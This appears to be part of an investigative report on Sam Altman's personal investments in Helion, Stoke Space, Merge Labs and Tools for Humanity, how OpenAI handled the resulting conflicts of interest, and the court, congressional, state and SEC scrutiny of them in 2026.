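Altman suggested to OpenAI's board in late 2022 that the company explore working with Helion, and the two companies signed their first energy agreement in 2024. Altman was then OpenAI's chief executive and Helion's chair, though he said he was recused on both sides. As of May 2026, OpenAI had not bought or received any power from Helion, and Altman told the court that the agreement gave OpenAI the chance to buy some later.

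Altman also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing capacity, and that he had done this work while he chaired Helion. Staying out of one contract doesn't separate the two jobs. Decisions about how much electricity OpenAI needs, how soon, and whether to sign with gas, solar or conventional nuclear suppliers first all affect how much it might buy from Helion, even when Helion isn't discussed.

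### The $500 million proposal

In 2024, Helion's seventh test machine, Polaris, was supposed to produce more electricity than it used. Helion missed that target and had not published a new date by April 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. It was also running low on cash. Altman proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a funding round expected to reach $1 billion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025.

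According to the court document, Altman's stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025. That is 31 percent of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation, close to the "roughly one-third" he confirmed on the stand. The table shows what the same shares would be worth at the valuations Helion has sought or reached since, without adjusting for dilution (the fall in his percentage when the company issues new shares).

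| Valuation of Helion | Multiple of $5.4 billion | Altman's stake | Gain on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025 round) | 1.0 | $1.65 billion | none |
| $15 billion (reduced target, spring 2026) | 2.8 | $4.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026 round) | 2.9 | $4.7 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $35 billion (proposal to OpenAI) | 6.5 | $10.7 billion | $9.0 billion |

Dilution makes little difference here. If the $35 billion included $1 billion of new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion and Altman's stake about $10.4 billion.

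OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4 percent of Helion at that price. For every dollar OpenAI put in, Altman's shares would have gained about $18 on paper. A small purchase can have this effect because investors value a private company by multiplying the latest share price by all its shares, including those nobody has traded. Altman could not have sold his third of Helion, which had no revenue, for $10.7 billion. But he has borrowed against startup shares before, and a lender would probably accept the higher price as a starting point.

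Nobody has reported who chose the $35 billion figure. It may have come from Helion's management, and Altman may have believed in it. Fusion could be worth far more than that to whoever gets it working first. Altman had more of his own money in Helion than in any other company, which suggests that his enthusiasm was real but also meant that OpenAI could not rely on his opinion of the price.

Altman also asked the Japanese investment group SoftBank to back Helion while it was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Business Today reported. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. Son may have simply liked fusion, or he may have wanted to please Altman, who partly owned Helion, while SoftBank negotiated a place in one of the world's most sought-after investments. If SoftBank invested to please him, Altman was using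 OpenAI's bargaining power for his own benefit, and a review of OpenAI's own contracts would not have revealed it.

### Did the refusal show that the safeguards worked?

OpenAI declined to invest, which Altman's defenders can fairly cite as evidence that its conflict-of-interest safeguards worked. Altman took no part in the formal decision, and staff who studied the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. The company turned down its own chief executive on a deal worth $9 billion to him, which suggests he could not get whatever he wanted from OpenAI. Bret Taylor, the board chair, told the court that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts, The Mendocino Voice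 (2026) reported.

Critics can reply that OpenAI's staff should never have had to consider such a request. The House Oversight Committee, quoting the *Journal*, wrote that some employees were "unnerved" by the proposal. They avoided a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

Musk's lawsuit was already under way, so some of this may have been the usual caution of employees at a company in litigation. It would still have harmed the review, because directors who are not fusion experts need sceptics to write down their reasons. If an engineer who thinks the machine won't work says so only over lunch, the directors may never hear about it. OpenAI reached a decision anyway, but possibly with less candid advice than it would have had about a supplier its chief executive did not own.

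The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because the proposal was easy to refuse. Helion was behind schedule and short of cash, and the proposed valuation was more than six times its last one. If Altman had instead asked OpenAI to invest at an $8 billion valuation, the increase would have looked like ordinary growth and still made him almost $800 million richer on paper. The refusal is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have handled that request.

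It is also unclear why OpenAI refused, and the published summaries of the *Journal*'s report do not specify whether the audit committee, the full board or the finance staff made the decision. If OpenAI refused because it needed the cash for data centres, its conflict-of-interest rules had little to do with the decision. Another OpenAI leader besides Altman also had an interest in the outcome. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) named Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a Helion backer.

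Kirtley could instead have taken the request directly to OpenAI's independent directors. Staff would then have assessed a proposal from an outside company, though they would still have known that Altman owned a third of it.

### The power agreement and the board exit

On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion. OpenAI would get a guaranteed share of Helion's output, initially 12.5 percent. The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035; a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Axios' source described a basic framework with many conditions still unmet, including where Helion would build the plants.

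The two companies reached an agreement that month. Business Today described it as a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Altman testified in May that he knew of the agreement but not its details, which is consistent with his having recused himself. His recusal also meant that the executive who spends much of his time looking for energy could not help OpenAI with what might become an enormous source of it.

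The quantities are hard to take literally. If 5 gigawatts is 12.5 percent of Helion's output in 2030, the total would be 40 gigawatts. Helion's 2023 agreement with Microsoft is for 50 megawatts, starting in 2028. Helion would have to go from nothing to 50 megawatts in two years, then increase its output 800-fold in the next two.

Altman left Helion's board as these talks became public. According to Reuters, he said the two roles had become untenable now that OpenAI was considering partnerships with Helion. In a post on X, quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, he wrote that "from a governance perspective this will make things easier for both companies", and said he would keep his financial interest and stay out of negotiations. Kirtley thanked him for his vision and wrote that the change would let the companies explore partnerships to supply "zero-carbon,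 safe electricity to the world". After the testimony in May, a Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI, and called him a longtime champion of the company.

Leaving Helion's board ended Altman's duty of loyalty to the company as a director, but he kept his shares, so he had as much to gain as before from a contract favorable to Helion.

### How a customer can raise a supplier's value without buying shares

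Suppose a boatyard has designed an untested electric ferry, and investors give it a one in ten chance of working. If the ferry works, the yard will be worth $100 million with no orders yet, or $300 million if a ferry line has already ordered 40 boats. The order raises the yard's expected value from $10 million to $30 million without making the ferry any more likely to work. The yard can also use the order to get a bank loan for a bigger workshop.

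OpenAI's agreement apparently gives it the right to buy Helion's power but no obligation to. If fusion fails or costs too much, OpenAI can buy its electricity elsewhere, and it loses nothing unless it paid in advance. The agreement is therefore much less risky for OpenAI than the $500 million investment would have been. For an investor in Helion, the agreement is mainly a sign of demand from one of the world's largest users of computing power, though an investor might discount it because Altman runs OpenAI.

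Business Today reported that Helion had cited its contract with OpenAI in talks with prospective investors. OpenAI had refused to buy Helion shares, which would have raised the value of Altman's stake, but then signed a contract that could help to raise it. This would not make the contract improper, and other technology companies are making similar bets. Google, for example, has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, one of Helion's rivals. The price and conditions of OpenAI's agreement would show whether it got a good deal, but neither OpenAI nor Helion has published them.

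### Helion's fundraising since the refusal

Without OpenAI, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. It raised $465 million in June 2026 at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion, then added $35 million in September, bringing the round to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026).

After the June investment, the older shares were worth about $15 billion in total. If Altman had neither bought nor sold any since December, his were worth about $4.6 billion, a gain of nearly $3 billion in six months. OpenAI had not bought any shares, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from the power agreement. Polaris had also made progress, running on fusion fuel and reaching temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius. Mathur linked the round to the demand for electricity from AI data centres.

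Helion's June valuation of $15.5 billion supports the people at OpenAI who said no. It was less than half the $35 billion valuation at which Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest. If OpenAI had invested $500 million at the higher valuation, its shares would have been worth about $221 million at the June valuation. Altman could answer that OpenAI's backing and $1 billion in the bank would have made Helion worth more. They probably would have, but it is hard to believe that they account for the $19.5 billion difference.

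Even the June price is linked to OpenAI, because Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor, led the round. Business Today called Thrive "closely associated with Altman". The firm has a reason to stay on good terms with him, and if Helion ever supplies OpenAI with cheap power, Thrive will profit from both companies. Other investors in the round had less obvious reasons to do Altman a favour. They included Lux Capital, Peak XV Partners and Bill Ford, the executive chair of the carmaker Ford.

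In October, the US government said it planned to invest $175 million in Helion in return for non-voting shares, according to Stenlund (2026) in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, which cited the *Financial Times*. The money is for developing chips that can handle the huge electrical pulses Helion's machines need. Stiffler (2026), in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*, called the award "potential", so it may not have been final. Altman still owned about a third of the company, according to Stenlund.

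Helion's technology has advanced more slowly than its funding. In September, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that the company was hedging on how soon it would sell electricity, and Stiffler described uncertainty over the 2028 date for supplying Microsoft. To supply OpenAI with 5 gigawatts by 2030, Helion would have to complete its first plant and then build on a vastly larger scale. Neither company has announced that OpenAI has bought any power.

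### Stoke Space

In the summer of 2025, Altman approached Stoke Space, a company in Kent, Washington, that is building a fully reusable rocket. He wanted OpenAI to work with it on data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. According to Goel's *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, one version of the plan was for OpenAI to make a series of investments, possibly running into billions of dollars, that ended in a controlling stake. Business Today reported that he also suggested buying the company outright. Neither deal happened, and by December 2025 the *Journal* had reported that the talks were no longer active, though Wallstreetcn wrote that discussions about launching rockets together continued into 2026. In February 2026 Altman publicly called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some of the people involved.

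Business Today and Wallstreetcn wrote that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, while GeekWire called Altman himself the investor. The couple share a family office and may not separate their investments carefully. The distinction makes little difference to the conflict of interest, because money that goes to a spouse usually benefits the household. The size of the stake is unknown, so it is unclear how much a deal would have been worth to them. A full takeover would have benefited them more directly than a new funding round, since a buyer normally pays shareholders for their shares.

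Some OpenAI directors did not know about the talks, according to Wallstreetcn. A chief executive can reasonably sound out an ordinary company before telling the board, but when his family owns part of the company, the directors need to know sooner because they also have to judge why he picked it.

### Helion and Merge Labs compared

| | Helion | Merge Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's shares | About a third, worth $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 | None, according to his spokesman |
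| His board seat | Chair from 2015; left the board in March 2026 | Director when OpenAI invested, and still one in April 2026 |
| Who proposed that OpenAI invest | Altman | Unknown; he "encouraged" it, according to unnamed sources |
| Amount | About $500 million, half of the planned round | Undisclosed, but the largest part of a $252 million round |
| Did OpenAI buy shares? | No | Yes |
| Other agreements | A right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035 | Joint research on AI models |
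| Outcome | Helion raised $500 million without OpenAI, at less than half the proposed valuation | Merge Labs got its money and has no product yet |

OpenAI turned down Helion, in which Altman had billions of dollars at stake, and invested in Merge Labs, in which he apparently had no money at stake. Its directors may have decided differently for that reason, which would be to their credit. But Helion was also asking for more money, at a price that investors would not pay a few months later, so OpenAI might have refused even if Altman had owned no shares.

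No one has reported that employees were uneasy about Merge Labs, but that is weak evidence that they were comfortable with it. The public learned about the Slack channel only after reporters spent months looking into Altman's investments, and those reporters would have been less interested in a smaller deal in which he owned nothing.

The sharpest contrast between Helion and Merge Labs is in how Altman handled his board seats. He gave up his seat at Helion because OpenAI might do more business with it. Business Today (2026) reported that he acknowledged serving on both boards would create a conflict of interest if the companies became partners. OpenAI and Merge Labs became partners in January 2026, two months before he left Helion's board, and he was still on the Merge Labs board in April. Resigning from that board would also do more to reduce his conflict of interest. He still owned a third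 of Helion after leaving its board, but if he really has no shares in Merge Labs, the board seat is his only formal tie to the company.

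## Tools for Humanity: shared founders and a possible business link

Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig worked together at Tools for Humanity before they helped start Merge Labs. Tools for Humanity sells a way to tell people from bots. OpenAI is a possible customer, and its products are one reason people need such a check. Altman very probably owns part of Tools for Humanity, but no one has published how much. OpenAI has not announced any business with the company.

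### The Orb, World ID and WLD

Altman and Blania founded Tools for Humanity in 2019. The company's *Building technology for humans in the age of AI* lists Blania as chief executive and Altman as chairman. The company's main project is World, formerly called Worldcoin, a network that lets people prove online that they are human.

To join, a person looks into an Orb, a round white device with a camera, about the size of a beach ball, according to TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*. The Orb scans the person's irises, whose patterns differ from person to person, and the system turns them into a unique code. If nobody has registered that code before, the person gets a World ID, which can show an app that a human is behind an account. Each person can register only once, so the check should also stop someone from running a thousand accounts. This is usually called proof of personhood.

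People who sign up can also receive WLD, World's cryptocurrency. Americans have been able to do so since the spring of 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*). By early 2026, World had about 38 million app users and 17.8 million verified people, according to Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'*, which is based on an interview with Blania. He said that "everything below hundreds of millions doesn't mean much to us".

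In 2026, Tools for Humanity changed its business plan so that it would charge apps for checking their users while keeping the service free for those users, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. It had also announced layoffs and planned to shrink in most of its markets. A month later, the World Foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). Under the new fees, any app that used World ID, including one of OpenAI's, could end up paying Altman's other company.

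### Altman's shares and tokens

Core Memory called Altman the "major backer" of World, which suggests that he put in money as well as time. Investors have reportedly valued Tools for Humanity at about $3 billion, so each 1 percent would be worth about $30 million, but nobody has reported what percentage Altman owns.

Altman may also own World tokens. Fortune (2023) reported that World's white paper set aside 75 percent of the eventual supply for the community, 13.5 percent for investors, 9.8 percent for the initial development team and 1.7 percent as a reserve. As a founder and a backer, Altman might qualify for both the investors' and the team's tokens, which total 23.3 percent of the supply. A company representative declined to comment on his share.

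WLD tokens create a different problem from shares in a private startup because they trade all day and their price responds to news about OpenAI. Helion's valuation changes when it raises money, which may be once a year. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, WLD fell almost 10 percent. Fortune (2023) reported that it then rose almost 40 percent as the board considered taking him back, and was at about $2.40 after dipping below $2. Someone who held 10 million tokens from the low point would have gained more than $4 million in a few days.

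WLD gives its owners no claim on OpenAI's profits, but some traders treat it as though it did. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman's WLD Extends Rally After Eightco Reveals 8.4% Stake* called the token a proxy for AI companies' stock listings. Eightco owns both WLD and an indirect stake in OpenAI. If Altman holds many tokens, an OpenAI announcement could make him richer within hours, even if OpenAI never paid Tools for Humanity anything.

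### Running two companies at once

Blania still runs Tools for Humanity, and Foresight Institute's *Alex Blania* also lists him as a co-founder of Merge Labs. Herbig's position is less clear. Both men reportedly said they would keep their existing jobs, but Sourcery described Herbig's work at Tools for Humanity as prior experience in its newsletter on the Merge Labs launch, and gave no current title for him at either company.

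Altman is more involved than some earlier reports implied. In 2023, a source told Fortune that he had no "day-to-day role" at Tools for Humanity, and the press later predicted that he would have none at Merge Labs either. But Blania told the newsletter Sourcery that he and Altman have weekly updates and are "both involved in the major decisions", which Sourcery took to apply to both companies. A chairman can take part in major decisions without managing a company day to day. At Merge Labs, though, those decisions surely include how much help to ask of OpenAI, the decision on which Altman's loyalties are most divided.

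The most obvious problem with sharing executives is that they have less time for each company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning orb startup says employees should only care about work* that Tools for Humanity expected total commitment, and that anyone who felt differently "should just not be here". Blania was already helping to start a second company by then. Within about seven months, Tools for Humanity was cutting staff. There is no evidence that Merge Labs had anything to do with the layoffs, but a company cutting staff could use its chief executive's full attention. Merge Labs launched without a chief executive and could also use one who is fully focused on it.

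Founders may also be tempted to move their best engineers to the newer company, and an engineer who works for both may have promised each of them the rights to the same invention. No one has reported either problem, and the companies have not published any agreement on sharing people or patents. Their technologies don't overlap much, since Tools for Humanity photographs eyes and Merge Labs plans to read brains with ultrasound.

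Investors in Tools for Humanity might also ask whether brain-computer interfaces were an opportunity that belonged to their company, because Blania was running it when he, Altman and Herbig began meeting brain scientists. Their case looks weak because Tools for Humanity had no reported plans for a brain device, and its investors may have agreed to the arrangement privately.

### Has OpenAI done business with World?

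No investment, payment or signed partnership between OpenAI and Tools for Humanity has come to light. The best evidence that there was none before 2026 is the list Musk's lawyer showed in court of Altman's holdings in companies that had done business with OpenAI. Tools for Humanity was not among the nine companies that Reuters named from the list, and the lawyer had a strong reason to include it if he could. Altman may still have a stake in it, because a company with no OpenAI deals would not belong on the list.

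Blania appeared with Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, at an OpenAI Forum event about Worldcoin in October 2023, according to the invitation, OpenAI's *In-Person Event* (2023). The event gave World some free publicity, but it was not a business deal.

Asked six months later about a partnership with OpenAI, Blania said there were "some natural things in how we might and will work together", but he was not ready to announce anything. Rowe (2024), in *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin eyeing partnerships with PayPal and OpenAI*, took the remark from a Bloomberg report. The remark suggests that Blania wanted a deal and perhaps that the two companies had discussed one, but OpenAI's view is not on record.

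The most specific report came from *Forbes* on 28 January 2026, thirteen days after OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs. Citing unnamed sources, *Forbes* reported that OpenAI was developing a social network for humans only and might use the Orb to keep bots out. The Block's *OpenAI social network could tap World's eyeball-scanning Orbs* (2026) noted that the team was also considering Apple's Face ID. According to Gizmodo, the project was at a very early stage and had fewer than 10 people. The *Forbes* report described OpenAI's internal plans and did not establish that the companies were negotiating. The price of WLD still jumped, as Biometric Update's *World token surges but biometric social media network is mostly more noise* reported with some scepticism.

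World announced partnerships with Tinder, Zoom, DocuSign and others in April 2026, but not with OpenAI. It also made the protocol behind World ID open source so that any app could build it in, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That means OpenAI could start using World ID without the large, negotiated contract that directors would normally see. No deal between the two companies had become public by late 2026.

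OpenAI might have good reasons to choose the Orb. Face ID checks that the person holding a phone matches the face stored on it, so it can't tell whether someone has opened ten accounts on ten phones. Fortune (2023) reported that World's team has argued that only iris scans can reliably prove that someone is a unique person. But users would have to find an Orb, and OpenAI would be tying itself to a company with a long history of privacy problems. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026) lists ten places, including Kenya and Germany, where regulators have raised concerns. Some authorities suspended World's operations or ordered it to delete data.

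Altman would be a poor judge of how much those concerns should count. At a 2025 privacy conference, he attributed worries about the company's technology to a "fundamental tension" with progress, according to the conference's host, an association of privacy professionals (IAPP, 2025).

World could gain far more from such a deal than the fees. Suppose OpenAI's social network attracted 100 million people and paid World ten cents to verify each one. OpenAI would pay only $10 million, but World would have over five times as many verified people as in early 2026, and the price of its token would probably rise sharply. A board that looked only at the size of the contract would badly underestimate Altman's financial interest in it.

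### Does OpenAI's growth help World without a deal?

Critics have argued since at least 2023 that Worldcoin was solving problems that OpenAI had created. Better language models make bots more convincing, which gives websites more reason to pay for proof that their users are human. World markets itself on this need. Altman told the audience at an Orb event that the world needed a way of "authenticating humans in the age of AGI", TIME reported, and Blania predicted that AI would soon drive almost all internet traffic.

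Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Benzinga that having the same person behind the problem and the solution "is going to make people distrust the solution". Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, called the situation "the absolute opposite" of a conflict of interest. He said Altman had foreseen the problem and helped build a solution, and that any company could use World's protocol, whether or not it makes AI. Openness is a good answer to the fear that World would favour OpenAI over its competitors, but it does not address whether Altman could make money from World through his decisions at OpenAI.

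A better defence is that many companies benefit from the growth of AI, including chipmakers, power companies and World's competitors in online identity. OpenAI is also only one source of bots. If it closed, people could still make them with models from Google, Anthropic or Chinese laboratories, and websites would still want to keep them out. If every investment that gained from AI's growth counted as a serious conflict, AI executives could invest in very few companies.

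Suppose a town's head of roads also owns a tyre shop. More traffic helps every tyre shop in town, so nobody would fault him for benefiting from it. But he also decides how quickly to repair potholes, and he sells more tyres when repairs are slow. That gives him a conflict of interest even if he fixes every pothole promptly.

OpenAI has to decide whether its agents should identify themselves as AI when they use other companies' websites, whether to build its own free check that a user is human, and whether to support laws that require proof of personhood. Each decision could raise or lower demand for World ID, and OpenAI could make any of them without signing a contract that would prompt a conflict review. There is no evidence that World's interests have influenced these decisions. But if Altman owns a large stake in World, OpenAI's directors should treat them as conflicts of interest as well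 as product policy.

### Compared with Merge Labs

OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs is documented, and Altman reportedly has no equity in the company. Sourcery reported, as SiliconANGLE had suggested, that the largest check came directly from OpenAI rather than from its venture arm. The situation may be reversed at Tools for Humanity, where Altman very probably has money at stake and OpenAI has no known financial tie.

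Tools for Humanity is therefore a smaller concern for now, but a contract between it and OpenAI could be a more serious conflict than the Merge Labs investment. Altman could profit both from the contract itself and from its effect on the token's price. To judge the conflict, OpenAI's directors would need to know how many shares and tokens he holds, including any held through his family office.

The two companies' fortunes are also linked because both need Blania's attention. OpenAI is helping to fund Merge Labs in a year when Tools for Humanity has been laying people off. If Tools for Humanity suffers because Blania's attention is divided, OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs could cost Altman money.

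## What courts, officials and disclosure rules have brought to light

Most of the firm figures on Altman's investments came out in May 2026, when he had to answer questions under oath from Elon Musk's lawyer in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. That same month, a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general asked for more information. A stock market listing would require OpenAI to publish some of it. Neither the lawsuit nor the requests have yet produced a document about Merge Labs.

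### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI roughly $38 million in its early years, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He sued for breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets for something other than its purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else), arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity by turning it into a business for their own gain. His complaint also accused Altman of self-dealing by steering OpenAI towards companies he partly owned, such as Helion, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*.

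On 12 May, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine companies in which Altman had holdings. The list bears on the self-dealing accusation because all nine had done business with OpenAI. Reuters described each company and gave the value of some of Altman's stakes.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
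| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by then |
| Lattice | Software for managing staff | Not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported |
| Formation Bio | Drug development with AI | Not reported |

The four values total about $2.6 billion, about two-thirds of it from Helion. As Reuters described it, the list shows what Altman owned, but not what OpenAI paid each company or who approved the deals.

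Merge Labs may be missing from the list because Altman has no shares in it, or only because OpenAI announced the investment after the list's cut-off date.

### A verdict about dates

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. He had three years to bring his claims, and OpenAI had argued that he could not complain of any harm before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the case.

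On the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about timing, The Decoder (2026) noted. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026), but that finding was about when Musk should have sued. After the verdict, OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an "after-the-fact contrivance", The American Bazaar reported. The jurors did not make that finding, nor did they decide whether Altman and Brockman had misused the charity or whether Altman had used OpenAI to enrich himself.

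Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, and it is unclear whether Musk has filed it.

A successful appeal probably wouldn't settle any questions about Merge Labs. Musk's main claims concern OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and OpenAI announced the Merge Labs investment well over a year after he sued. Nobody appears to have sued over that investment.

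### What Congress asked for

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, four days before Altman testified. He asked for a briefing by 22 May from OpenAI's chief legal officer, or another officer who oversees the audit committee, on how the company identifies and prevents conflicts of interest. He also asked for all documents since 2015 relating to the audit committee, and every past and present conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers, by the same date.

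Comer's letter asks only for a briefing from an officer other than Altman, although The Decoder reported that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony. OpenAI could legally decline the request. The committee could follow the letter with a subpoena, but there is no report that it has.

Comer wrote that he was investigating whether capital from nonprofits was going into startups to "artificially inflate valuations". He gave the Helion proposal as his main example and did not mention Merge Labs. The Merge Labs deal doesn't fit his theory well, because he was worried about charitable donations, and the money for the deal probably came from OpenAI's business, which is funded by investors and customers.

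His document request would cover Merge Labs anyway. If the audit committee reviewed the investment, its minutes and any memos it received would count as documents relating to the committee. A complete reply could show whether the directors reviewed the deal before OpenAI agreed to it, what they knew about Altman's part in it and whether he recused himself. A complete reply with nothing on Merge Labs would suggest that the committee did not review the investment.

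OpenAI did not immediately respond when Wieder asked about the letter. More than six months after the deadline, neither a reply from the company nor any committee findings appear to be public.

### What ten states asked the SEC for

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote on 12 May to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. They asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings because they were concerned about state pensions. Pension funds often invest through index funds, which buy the shares of every company in a stock index, so the states would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

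The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They also argued that because he has no direct equity in OpenAI, his finances have "only limited alignment" with the company's, as quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted as Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. The *Journal* named only six of the states, a number some later coverage repeated, but West Virginia's announcement lists all ten.

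Columbia Gorge News listed what the attorneys general want OpenAI to disclose:

- all of Altman's personal investments, direct or indirect, in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future
- every deal in which he sought OpenAI's money or business for a company in which he has a financial interest, and how the board handled it
- why the board removed him in November 2023, what it found about his candour and what OpenAI has done about it since
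- how OpenAI will manage and disclose his conflicts after it goes public

The request about past deals would cover both the rejected Helion investment and the agreements OpenAI signed. But it applies only to companies in which Altman has a financial interest, so OpenAI could answer it fully without mentioning Merge Labs if he has no shares, options or pay there. Only the request about managing future conflicts is broad enough to include a board seat.

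The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law. In any case, SEC staff review a company's filings before it lists, and the agency publishes its correspondence with the company afterwards. Those letters may show whether the staff asked about Altman's investments. A group of states also sent OpenAI a subpoena in June, but Fortune (2026) described that investigation as one into possible harm to users.

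### An early complaint about Merge Labs

The consumer group Public Citizen questioned the Merge Labs deal in September 2025, four months before OpenAI announced the investment. In the group's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, co-president Robert Weissman urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject OpenAI's restructuring. He cited the planned startup as an example of Altman's overlapping roles and asked how the deal would fit with Altman's legal duties as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit. He also questioned whether rushing into brain-computer interfaces was compatible with the nonprofit's ethics commitments.

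Weissman acknowledged that the reporting was "murky", and some of his assumptions now look doubtful. He thought Altman probably had a "profit stake" in Merge Labs, which Altman's spokesman has since denied. He also expected Merge Labs to partner with Tools for Humanity, but the two companies, which share founders, have not announced a partnership. His question about Altman's duties does not depend on either assumption.

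Both attorneys general allowed the restructuring the following month, and the conditions they published do not mention Merge Labs. One condition that could help with deals like the Merge Labs investment, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's published terms, required the Foundation to have at least two directors who do not also sit on the business's board by late October 2026. Those directors would not approve the business's investments, but they could question an investment without having voted for it.

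In May 2026, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Among other things, it wanted him to assess whether the company's governance protects against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Two months later, Bracy, a member of the coalition, wrote that Bonta's office had responded to a public records request by confirming an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. She did not describe its scope, so it is unclear whether it covers Altman's investments.

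### Whether politics or rivalry explains the scrutiny

According to Bloomberg, OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Others have questioned the officials' motives too. Comer and the ten attorneys general are all Republicans, and Comer supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing*, an article in the partisan outlet Raw Story, accused Republicans of ignoring the Trump family's investments while pursuing Altman's.

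Comer sent his letter in the middle of the trial and based it on press reports, mainly the *Journal*'s April investigation. He described Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion but left out OpenAI's refusal, which is the best fact in the company's favour. The attorneys general wrote as though self-dealing had been proved, but no court has found that Altman engaged in it.

Whatever the motives behind the complaints, Altman confirmed under oath that he owns about a third of Helion and that he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with it. Republicans were also not the only ones to complain. Public Citizen objected to Altman's overlapping roles eight months before Comer did, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks in full.

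Party loyalty also explains little here, because Altman and Musk are both allies of President Trump, according to the *Journal*'s May report. About a week before the attorneys general wrote, SOC Investment Group made a similar request about Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SOC asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings carefully because it doubted the reliability of the company's financial figures.

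Comer's possible political motives for targeting Altman aren't a good reason to withhold the documents. OpenAI promised California in 2025 that it would have robust conflict-of-interest policies, and publishing them would address concerns from both Democrats and Republicans.

### What a stock listing would make public

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed paperwork with the SEC for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." In a confidential filing, SEC staff comment on drafts of the prospectus, which describes the company to prospective shareholders, before the public sees it. The company normally has to publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting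 the offering to investors.

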